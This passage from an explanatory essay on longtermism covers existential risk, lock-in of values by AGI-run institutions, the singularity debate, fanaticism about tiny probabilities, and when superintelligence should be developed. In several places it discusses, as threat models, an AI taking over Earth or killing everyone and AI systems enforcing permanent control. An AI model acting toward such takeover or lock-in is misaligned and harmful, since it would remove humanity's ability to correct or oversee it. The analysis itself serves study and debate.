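where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. It makes sense for them to move workers and scientists from C to H. Under a range of assumptions, a society that did this optimally would drive the risk towards zero.

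Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But the risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology rather than consumption, and safety research can produce dangerous technology too. For example, a machine that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Societies also don't spend optimally on safety, because each country would rather leave the expense to the others.

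Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but he expects those to take millennia, which would leave the danger in place for too long.

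In a footnote, he sets aside one further possibility, that artificial intelligence will end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks. A singularity could matter most here. It would be one of the perils, perhaps the worst, but it could also shorten the dangerous period by compressing thousands of years of technological change into decades, and it might leave behind something that kept later risks low.

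### Guardians that can be copied

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

Such an institution must first preserve its purpose. Written constitutions leave room for disagreement about what their authors meant, but a digital mind could be stored whole and consulted. Storage errors are easy to control. If a particular bit has an independent one in a million chance of being corrupted in each of three copies between checks, the chance that it is wrong in a majority of them is about three in a trillion. If copies were kept in many places, some would also survive any local disaster.

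The institution then needs staff who stay loyal to its purpose. People have other goals too, and eventually they retire. AI systems could do all the work instead, if engineers learned how to give them the intended goals. A system's goals might still change as it learns from experience, so whenever a hard question arose, the institution could start fresh copies of the original, brief them in different ways, and let them debate. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

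Finally, the institution must be able to resist any attempt to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic power. It could then build enough loyal machines to outnumber everyone else, watch for attempts to make weapons of mass destruction, and stop rivals from leaving to settle space. Most natural disasters that threaten people do so by blocking sunlight, which would do little harm to a civilisation of machines with other energy sources.

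An institution of this kind could lower s, the risk after the perils, by preventing wars and engineered pandemics indefinitely, but it could equally preserve a tyranny.

### Other ways for the future to become fixed

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that several developments this century could have effects that last about as long as civilisation. He roughly estimates that our uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, will fall by about a third by 2100. He attributes most of that fall to things other than extinction or AI takeover.

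Some of these developments would give people more control over the future. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers could also design their successors and subjects to agree with them, so a dictatorship would have little need to spy on anyone. Individuals might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

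Others would remove the causes of past upheavals. Once a civilisation had discovered all the important technologies, no new invention could upset the balance of power. A single dominant country would have no foreign rivals, and several countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforced.

Even without a dominant power, the division of territory could become permanent if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever arrived first could keep what they had taken. MacAskill thinks the race to claim territory could begin soon after a rapid rise in machine intelligence, much sooner than the millennia Thorstad had in mind. His reason is that launching small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies within reach, would probably take no more energy than the Sun puts out in a few hours. A catastrophe in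 one system also could not easily spread to the others, so dispersal could bring the lasting safety that the time of perils hypothesis requires.

Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. They might secure it for ten years, use those years to secure it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure it for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance that they lose power is 10% in the first stage and halves in each later one. The chance that they never lose it is then about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every stage, they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten thousand years and a 12% chance of lasting ten million, but they will certainly lose power eventually.

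MacAskill also doubts that extinction is uniquely permanent. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks the odds are about even that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation too. The loss would then be the difference in value between its civilisation and ours, so an AI takeover would be more like a lock-in of bad values than like an empty universe.

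### Reasons to doubt such permanence

Finnveden and colleagues claim that extreme stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps hardly anyone would choose to build an institution that its founders could never change. Groups that wanted one would have to agree on its goals, which Finnveden and colleagues consider a larger obstacle than the cost.

They are also less sure that AI systems would stay loyal than that information would survive. Humans don't seem to store their values separately from the rest of their thinking, and if AGI doesn't either, learning new facts could change its goals. A majority vote among many copies removes random errors, but not errors that every copy makes. A cautious institution could forbid thinking that leads to change, including much of philosophy and science. But if it stopped technological progress too early, it might never leave the Earth, and the Sun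 would eventually destroy it.

But if the institution lets its members reflect, they might reach the same conclusions whatever views they started with. Finnveden and colleagues take seriously the possibility that very different societies would act alike after thinking about ethics for long enough. The future would then be stable, but nobody's choices this century would have determined what it was like.

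The historical evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that the need to replace old leaders was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg, who has studied how long dictators last, calculates that they would stay in power only four years longer on average if nobody aged. Most evidently lose power for other reasons, which an immortal ruler would also face.

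MacAskill acknowledges that new weapons ended past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches. Whether star systems will be easy to defend depends on technology that nobody has invented. The two routes to safety also conflict, because dispersal protects us only if people can escape to places that a controlling institution can't reach, and an institution that controls everyone must prevent that. A single controller would also expose everyone to its mistakes.

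Nobody could test whether an institution is reliable enough to be permanent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must have less than about a 0.007% chance of failing in each century. For a trillion years, that chance must be a million times smaller. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a million years of stagnation on Earth. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, though they say the arguments support, with some robustness, only a probability of at least 20%.

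These doubts reduce the chance of a permanent lock-in but don't make it negligible. Even a temporary lock-in could be important. One that lasted a million years and kept the risk of extinction near zero would be worth ten thousand centuries like the present one.

### Would machine intelligence accelerate?

All this assumes that the technology arrives. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the idea that self-improving machines will bring about a singularity depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. A project can go no faster than its slowest indispensable part, and computers run into physical limits. David Chalmers's 2010 defense of the hypothesis assumed that any increase in a machine's intelligence would bring at least a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent machines.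 Thorstad sees no good reason to expect this to continue for long.

The disagreement is over whether AI research speeds up faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and the research goes twice as fast whenever AI's ability doubles. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year, and that each later one takes k times as much work as the one before. The second then takes k/2 years, the third (k/2)² years, and so on. If k is 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. If k is 3, each takes one and a half times as long as the last, and the tenth alone takes about 38 years. So defenders of the hypothesis can accept that improvements get harder to find, provided that k is below 2.

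Bottlenecks rule out the infinite case. Suppose k is 1.5 but a tenth of the work, such as running experiments, can't be sped up. Research can then never exceed ten times its original speed. The first ten doublings still take only about 15 years and make the machines a thousand times more capable, but the next ten take more than six centuries. An explosion that soon slowed down could therefore still transform the world.

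For the same reason, showing that AI systems do a large share of AI research isn't enough. They could do 90% of it while the remaining 10% held up progress, or each discovery could take more than twice as much work as the last. Better evidence would be a rate of progress that kept rising after allowing for any extra computers, money and staff.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because it assumes only machines of roughly human ability. If Thorstad is right about growth, institutions run by AGI might arrive later and develop more slowly, but they would still be possible. Thorstad's objection is a bigger problem for MacAskill. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance would probably come to dominate because even a small lead grows quickly when progress feeds on itself, and he expects space settlement to follow soon for a similar reason. In 2025 he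 cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Those forecasts are about what machines will be able to do, and are little evidence of how fast they would improve afterwards.

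## Can very small probabilities of vast value decide a choice?

Someone who doubts that a singularity will bring lasting safety may still think there is a small chance it will. If she maximises expected value, that small chance can decide her choice. In Tarsney's calculation, nearly all the advantage of preventing catastrophes came from cases with a probability of one in a million or much less.

To take an extreme case, suppose a donor can either save a million lives for certain or fund a project that has a 10^−20 chance of saving 10^52 lives and will otherwise do nothing. That chance is about the same as the chance of tossing 66 heads in a row. The project's expected value is

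10^−20 × 10^52 = 10^32 lives

so she should fund it and let the million people die. Fanaticism is the view that a minute probability of a vast enough good is better than any moderate good for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, includes bad outcomes too: however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some far greater disaster is worse.

At first, this makes the comparison simple, because one remote possibility outweighs the million lives and almost everything else. But suppose the donor realises that the project also has a 10^−30 chance of causing 10^70 deaths. This contributes −10^40 expected lives, which makes the 10^32 negligible, so she should save the million after all. A 10^−40 chance of saving 10^90 lives would reverse her decision again.

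Whether someone calculating expected value can stop considering ever more remote possibilities depends on how fast probability falls as outcomes get larger. If outcomes ten times as large are always a hundred times less likely, each contributes a tenth as much as the one before, and she can safely ignore the remotest ones. If they are only five times less likely, each contributes twice as much as the one before, and her decision always depends on the last possibility she thought of. A limit on the number of possible lives would end the sequence, but only if she were certain of the limit.

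Blaise Pascal's wager has a similar problem. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2009) argues that the wager fails because the probability is tiny and because some other god, no less likely to exist, might damn you for the same belief, not because the reward is so large. The title refers to the mistake of dismissing an argument as another Pascal's wager merely because the stakes are large.

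### The devil's tickets

Fanaticism, the view that a very small probability of vast value can decide a choice, is harder to reject than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², then 1,000 years with a probability of 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers your chance of getting them by only a thousandth, so it seems silly to refuse. After 693 swaps, your chance is about a half. After 50,000, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years, but the probability that it works is below 10^−21, so you will almost certainly die that night without even the one year you started with.

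If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first. Accepting this conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. You could avoid it by refusing one of the swaps, but then you are timid, meaning that at some point you won't accept a slightly lower probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff gets. Or you could deny transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Then comparing the tickets in pairs may not tell you which one to keep.

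The exact numbers don't matter, because a finite number of small steps leads from certainty to any positive probability. Beckstead and Thomas focus on the choice between timidity and fanaticism and leave the question of transitivity to others.

They give an example to show that timidity is worse than it sounds. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving lives would not be better, however many lives it could save. The first change to the raffle makes it save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it pays out and 999 in the rest. This is surely an improvement, since at worst one more person dies. The second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final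 raffle is better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

Timid theories also make our choices depend on places we can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain a billion happy people if some event occurs there, which has probability p. You have two options. The first has probability q of creating a billion happy people here, where q is a trillion times smaller than p, and it can succeed only if the distant event doesn't occur. The second creates a billion trillion happy people here if the event does occur, so it creates a trillion times as many people and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. But counting both galaxies, the first option raises the chance that happy people exist from p to p + q, while the second leaves that chance at p and makes the population larger. In some cases of this form, a timid theory implies that the second option is not better.

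Fanaticism has problems too. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and you receive 2^n units of value if that happens on toss n. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. A fanatic who has just won any prize would therefore give up something extra to exchange it for another game. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that fanatics must prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Someone who only suspects that fanaticism is true may end up choosing as a fanatic would, because fanatical theories will dominate her choices if she maximises expected utility across the moral theories she finds possible.

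### Ignoring minute probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton, who defended a view of this kind in 2019, calls it Nicolausian discounting. It lets the donor ignore a chance of 10^−20, which is the answer most people want.

The rule's result depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with a probability of one half. If "ten happy years" is a single outcome, its probability is well above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. If she follows the rule and ignores each of these, she ignores all of them, and the offer counts as worthless.

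Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, tail discounting. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and set aside those at each end with a total probability below some threshold, say one in a billion. We then compare the acts by the expected value of what remains, and use the tails only to break ties. The different ways of living ten happy years now count together, because they are all in the same part of the ranking. The 10^−20 chance of saving 10^52 lives falls in the top tail and is set aside.

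However, this theory is still timid, and rather extreme near the threshold. It ranks a 1.01-in-a-billion chance of saving one life above a 0.99-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives.

### Limits on value and aversion to risk

If value has an upper limit, expected value theory isn't fanatical. For example, if nothing could be more than a thousand times as good as saving a million lives, then no outcome with a chance below one in a thousand is worth giving up those lives for. If value has no upper limit, the theory is fanatical, because for any probability p and any sure good x, there is a good more than 1/p times as large as x, and a p chance of that good has a higher expected value than x.

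As discussed earlier, upper limits on value might support Dichotomy, but they have their own difficulties. Utilitarians usually reject them because they think helping a million people is a million times as good as helping one. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even less plausible, since an extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because there has already been a lot of suffering.

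Someone who accepts unlimited value might appeal to risk aversion, which expected utility theory represents by a utility that rises more slowly than value. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the project is worth 10^−20 × 10^26 = 10^6 and the million certain lives are worth only 1,000, so she still chooses the project. With the cube root, she would save the million, because the project would be worth only about 0.002 and the certain lives 100. But unless utility has an upper limit, she would still choose a project that offered enough lives, however small its chance of success.

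The philosopher Lara Buchak instead keeps the utilities unchanged and reweights the probabilities. In her risk-weighted theory, a chance p of a good y (and otherwise nothing) is worth R(p) × y, where the function R describes the agent's attitude to risk. A risk-averse agent might have R(p) = p^1.5. For her, the chance of 10^−20 has a weight of 10^−30, so the project is worth 10^22 lives and is again easily the better choice. Moderate risk aversion therefore lowers the value of a gamble but does not rule out fanaticism.

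### Risk aversion and human extinction

Risk aversion also gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that this could lead a utilitarian to favour extinction.

He explains the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected number, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational. With R(p) = p^1.5, she would value the gamble the same as seeing about 35 species for certain.

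Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to give humanity a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about a painless extinction. The table shows his assumptions, with each charity's effects in units of one in ten billion.

| Future | Value | Probability if you do nothing | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
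| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Middling | 10^13 | nearly 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The important assumption is that when a charity makes a long future more likely, it also makes a long miserable future slightly more likely. The Happy Future Fund still does well by expected value, gaining about 2 × 10^−10 × 10^19 = 2 billion units, while the Quiet End Foundation loses about 2,000.

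With R(p) = p^1.5, the ranking reverses. The Happy Future Fund increases the weight of the happy future by only 4.5 × 10^−13, because that future is so improbable. It increases the weight of the miserable future by 1.5 × 10^−10, over 300 times as much. Donating to it is therefore worse than doing nothing, while donating to the Quiet End Foundation is better. Pettigrew states the result for exponents above 1.5, but on his figures an exponent of 1.08 is enough to make donating to the Happy Future Fund worse than doing nothing.

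Pettigrew also argues that even donors who enjoy risk should support extinction. In one example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader has to choose between a dangerous route to the summit and going down. Five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should go down, because a person who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. If many people in each possible future are risk-averse, the same principle may apply to decisions about the future of humanity.

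Pettigrew doesn't claim to have proved that anyone should work for extinction, and he considers several replies. One is that art and science might make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. Another is to reject Buchak's theory, because it could lead Sheila to play safe twice and see 98 species when two gambles would have guaranteed 100. This may happen if she faces a second choice the next day, with a gamble that pays off exactly when the first one doesn't. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will take both gambles.

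The probabilities matter more than these replies suggest. If the long happy future had a probability of one half instead of one in a million, and the middling future were less likely by the same amount, the Happy Future Fund would be the best choice even with an exponent of 1.5. Pettigrew's donor rejects the fund because donating to it risks a terrible outcome for a very unlikely good one. An equally risk-averse donor who thought survival would probably go well could reach the opposite conclusion.

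### When the sum has no total

Every option discussed so far has had an expected value. But Wilkinson argues that the value of the future may not have one, even if every value it could take is finite.

He illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the result is worth 2^n/n, positive when n is odd and negative when n is even. So there is a probability of 1/2 of gaining 2, 1/4 of losing 2, 1/8 of gaining 8/3, 1/16 of losing 4, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

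1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms approach about 0.69. But if you take two positive terms for every negative one,

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …

they approach about 1.04, and with one positive term for every two negative ones they approach 0.35. Other orders give any total you like. Since nothing about the game makes one order the right one, it has no expected value. Expected value theory can't rank it above or below a certain gain of 1, or even say that it is as good as a second copy of itself.

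Nobody is likely to offer us this game, but Wilkinson thinks the distant future may resemble it. In his model, life spreads through space in isolated clusters. Each cluster has a fixed chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another. As the number of clusters grows, a disaster that destroys them all becomes less likely. The total value of the future is roughly proportional to the number of clusters and how long they last, and it is positive if life in them is good and negative if it is bad.

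For a simplified version of this model, which he calls the Aquila game, the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. Among large values, making the value four times as great only halves the chance of exceeding it. Ever larger values therefore contribute more and more to the sum. The good futures add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so there is no total.

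If you give any probability above zero to this model, the expected value of your whole future is undefined, whatever else you believe. You then can't use expected value to make even trivial choices, let alone to choose between policies on extinction. Wilkinson accepts that civilisation may be unable to grow for ever, but replies that we don't know this. However, his reply relies on giving full weight to a possibility that may be extremely improbable, which opponents of fanaticism refuse to do. A tail discounter with a fixed threshold would ignore the most extreme futures and be left with a finite sum.

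Wilkinson's repair also cuts off the extremes, but only temporarily. Let v(P) be the value that lies a fraction P of the way along the outcomes of an act, from worst to best. For example, v(0.5) is the median. Cut off a small fraction ε at each end and take the expected value of the rest. Then let ε shrink towards zero:

IV = lim ∫ v(P) dP, from P = ε to P = 1 − ε

If the result approaches a limit, Wilkinson calls that limit the act's invariant value. It equals the ordinary expected value whenever that exists. It is 0.69 for the Pasadena game and 0 for the Aquila game, because the Aquila game's good and bad halves mirror each other. Saving a life today without changing the odds for the distant future shifts the whole distribution up by the value of that life, and the invariant value rises by the same amount.

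To compare acts that change the odds, Wilkinson subtracts one act's v(P) from the other's before taking the limit. An older proposal, relative expectation theory, uses the same subtraction without the cuts, but it cannot rank two acts when one of them changes the probability of extinction.

The repair assumes that value adds up impartially, that risk aversion is a mistake, and that we should cut equally from both ends. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if we cut twice as much from the bottom as from the top, the Aquila game would come out infinitely good. Wilkinson defends equal cuts because no other method always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. But his theory breaks the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, should never change their ranking. He also warns that with a more complicated model of the future, even his theory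 might not give an answer.

Where the theory does give an answer, it is fanatical. If very good futures are more likely than equally bad ones, any increase in the chance of a long future, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson presented this in 2022 as support for an even stronger form of longtermism. But if very bad futures are more likely, the same increase is worse than any finite harm. The comparison becomes simple again, but its result depends entirely on whether good or bad outcomes are more likely at the far extremes of the distribution.

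Risk sensitivity offers another way out, if utility levels off quickly enough in both directions. (Wilkinson's own example, the square root, isn't quite enough. When the value quadruples, the utility doubles and the chance halves, so the contributions never shrink. A cube root would work.)

### Likely catastrophes and unlikely influence

Arguments about existential risk don't have to rely on tiny probabilities. The median estimate in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite was a 5% chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence. If that is right, people can take the risk seriously without accepting fanaticism.

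Yudkowsky rejects every argument for working on existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge impact. He says that if one danger has only a tiny chance of deciding humanity's fate, there should be another with equal stakes and a larger chance, and people should work on that one instead. This is good practical advice as long as such a danger exists and people can reduce it. But it doesn't resolve the paradox of the devil's tickets, which would arise even in a world without more likely dangers.

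A catastrophe can be likely even when any one person has only a minute chance of preventing it. Pettigrew describes a donation that would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million billion. If survival means at least 9 × 10^18 more years of human life, the donation is worth at least 9,000 years in expectation. The same money spent on malaria nets has a 90% chance of giving ten children 70 more years each, which is worth 630 years in expectation. Yet the donation to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly achieve nothing, even if extinction is quite likely.

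A donor asked Yudkowsky whether giving $100 on such grounds was a Pascal's wager, and he said no. He argued that it would be one only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of success, because a small contribution to a large effort always has a small effect on the odds.

Suppose that a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that 100 million people could each give $100. If every dollar helps equally, each donation cuts the risk by one in ten billion. If everyone ignored effects smaller than one in a billion, nobody would give, and the whole reduction in risk would be lost. Now suppose a stranger who claims to have magical powers asks the same people for $100 each and promises to save the world, and the chance that he is telling the truth is also one in ten billion. Unlike the donations, these payments don't add up to a larger chance of success. Even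 if everyone pays, the chance that he saves the world is still one in ten billion, because he is honest with everyone or with no one.

If the stakes were equal, someone who maximises expected value would treat a single $100 gift the same way in both cases. So would a tail discounter, because she sorts outcomes by their value, not by how they come about. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a 20% chance of extinction, neither outcome is in the tails, so she counts a one-in-ten-billion increase in the chance of survival in full, whether it comes from the programme or from magic. She could dismiss the stranger if he instead promised to add 10^52 lives to a future in which humanity survives anyway, because that outcome would fall in the top tail. To dismiss the programme, she would have to discount small chances of making a difference instead of small chances of an extreme outcome, and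 she would then also have to dismiss most reasons for voting in a large election.

The share of one in ten billion is an average. If the programme hires one more scientist for every $100,000 it receives, 999 donations in a thousand change nothing, and the remaining one has a thousand times the average effect. The calculation also assumes that the programme as a whole lowers the risk. If it raised the risk by one percentage point instead, each donation would raise the risk by as much as the donor hoped to lower it.

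## If only a few outcomes count, can we tell which act improves them?

A programme that raises the risk of extinction does more harm the larger the stakes are, so donors need to know whether a programme raises or lowers that risk. Suppose the other claims in favour of the simplification are true, so that futures fall into two groups, the better group lasts, and the probabilities are not minute. An agent comparing two acts then needs to know only how each changes P, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

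Imagine a government that can delay a dangerous technology by four years. Safety research during the delay would cut the risk that the technology causes a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. But the technology would also protect people from other dangers, so each year without it adds 0.1 points of other risk. The delay changes P by

0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = +0.1 points

If each year adds 0.15 points instead, the change is

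0.5 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.1 points

With 10^16 future lives at stake, the delay would save an expected ten trillion lives on the first estimate and lose ten trillion on the second. The estimates differ by one chance in 2,000 per year. A historian with 2,000 years of relevant records would expect to find two catastrophes on one estimate and three on the other, which is far too few to show which estimate is right. With 10^24 future lives at stake, both the gain and the loss would be a hundred million times larger, and the government would still not know which to expect.

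### Does it help to aim at the long term?

In a 2020 talk, Greaves responded to her own doubts about malaria nets by suggesting that we choose acts aimed at the far future from the start, such as attempts to reduce the risk of extinction or of a permanent dystopia. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, takes her to reason that long-run effects will usually decide how acts rank anyway, so an agent does best to focus on them. He argues that this doesn't escape complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

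His argument relies on a distinction between insensitive and sensitive causal links. An insensitive link would hold in a wide range of circumstances, as when a light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. Small changes in the circumstances would break a sensitive link. If helping an old lady across the road leads, through a series of delays, to the birth of a boy called Max, it does so only because countless other things happened exactly as they did.

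Sensitive effects usually give rise to simple cluelessness, which an agent can set aside. Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with, and usually arises when several insensitive causes push in different directions and nobody can predict their combined effect. Anyone who hopes to reduce existential risk is likely to face complex cluelessness, because only insensitive causes are reliable enough to use.

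Friederich's main example is research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. The research could lead to a working system that lowers temperatures. But once politicians think the system is available, they may try less hard to cut emissions, and the particles would change rainfall. These side effects would occur in many circumstances, so they are not remote accidents like the birth of Max. A small trial might not help measure them, because the trial itself could weaken the will to cut emissions.

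Other attempts to reduce existential risk could backfire too. Cutting nuclear stockpiles can make a first strike more tempting, because the victim would have less left to retaliate with. Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous to prepare for pandemics could cause one. A careful AI company that races to stay ahead of careless rivals could bring about advanced AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

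Friederich is less worried about malaria nets. Some writers predicted from the 1940s onwards that population growth in poor countries would end in ecological collapse, and decades of evidence now count against that prediction. GiveWell has also studied side effects such as insecticide resistance and harm to local markets for nets, and judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. However, studies like these cover years or decades and don't measure whether a larger population makes extinction more or less likely, which could matter much more in the long run. Friederich's reassurance about nets is therefore weaker than his case against Greaves's suggestion.

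He does not conclude that long-term work is a mistake. If existential risk is unusually high today, or if values will soon be locked in, he thinks such work may include excellent ways of doing good. But he finds it surprisingly hard to think of any without a serious chance of backfiring. Searching for asteroids may be one, since a better catalogue of orbits seems unlikely to do much harm. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, though, $100 spent on asteroids does less than a millionth as much good as $100 spent on reducing risks from superintelligence, where the danger of backfiring is much greater.

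### Should advanced AI come later?

The government's problem resembles a real dispute about whether to slow AI development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that governments should ban its development worldwide. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom said he thought AI should arrive only somewhat later than it otherwise would, to leave more time for preparation. He also favoured slower progress in computer hardware, partly because people with less computing power would need to understand AI better to build it. But he added that anyone who expected another technology to destroy humanity soon might want AI earlier.

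Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the question from the point of view of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them, including ageing. Suppose that, if it didn't kill everyone, it would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then give them a longer expected life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the chance would have to be below one third.

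Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let D be the risk of catastrophe at launch, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a rate r. Let m be people's annual risk of death now, which is 0.025, and m′ their annual risk after a successful launch, which is about 0.0007. A rearrangement of his equation shows that waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × D > m × (1 − D) − m′

The left side is the rate at which waiting reduces the risk. The right side is roughly the rate at which people who would have survived the launch die before it happens. If D is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the two sides are 0.021 and 0.019, so the best delay is only about eight months. If D starts at 50% instead, the best delay is about nine years. If D starts at 20% but research removes only a hundredth of it each year, waiting isn't worthwhile.

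The best delay is much longer for a utilitarian who cares about future generations. For her, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Suppose that this chance is 0.1% a year and that a successful launch would eliminate it. Then m becomes 0.001 and m′ becomes zero. With D at 20% and falling by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years instead of eight months. If the other risks total 1% a year, it is about eight years. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk but left it for future work.

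All these figures depend on the assumption that a delay simply gives safety researchers more time, but Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. A government might exempt military projects, and so shift AI development from civilian researchers to the military. Other countries might continue in secret. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trained new systems, so progress would be explosive once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept one later, when it would do more good.

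Suppose a five-year pause would reduce the risk from 20% to 11.8% if it worked as intended. If it instead shifted development to less careful groups, the risk would be 30%. If we ignore all other dangers, the pause is a good idea only if the chance of such a shift is below 45%. Well-informed people could easily disagree about whether that chance is 35% or 55%.

The effects of a pause also depend on who imposes it. A leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, and this pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive but notes that any lead is currently a matter of months. A government could impose a longer pause, but with more danger of bureaucracy and misuse of power. An international ban could stop development from moving elsewhere, but it might become permanent because no country would be left to continue the work.

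Bostrom expects safety research to make its fastest progress just after a system is ready, when researchers can test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of the cases he considers, he therefore recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. But a company with a finished system and close rivals will be under great pressure to deploy it without pausing.

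### Forecasts of the risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments, and could revise their forecasts along the way. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then, the organisers partly rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts.

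| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humans go extinct, or nearly so | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes this extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In 2025 the institute scored the questions settled by then and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The experts' median forecast for an AI winning gold in the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Participants' accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to their views about extinction, so we can't tell from these results which group to trust about 2100.

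People who agree on the level of risk can still disagree about what to do. Two people might both put the risk of extinction at 6%, while one thinks a four-year delay would lower it to 5.9% and the other thinks it would raise it to 6.1%. The level of risk limits how much an act can help, since no act can lower a 1% risk by more than one percentage point. But the delay in this example changes the risk by only a tenth of a point, so either group in the tournament could think it worthwhile or harmful.

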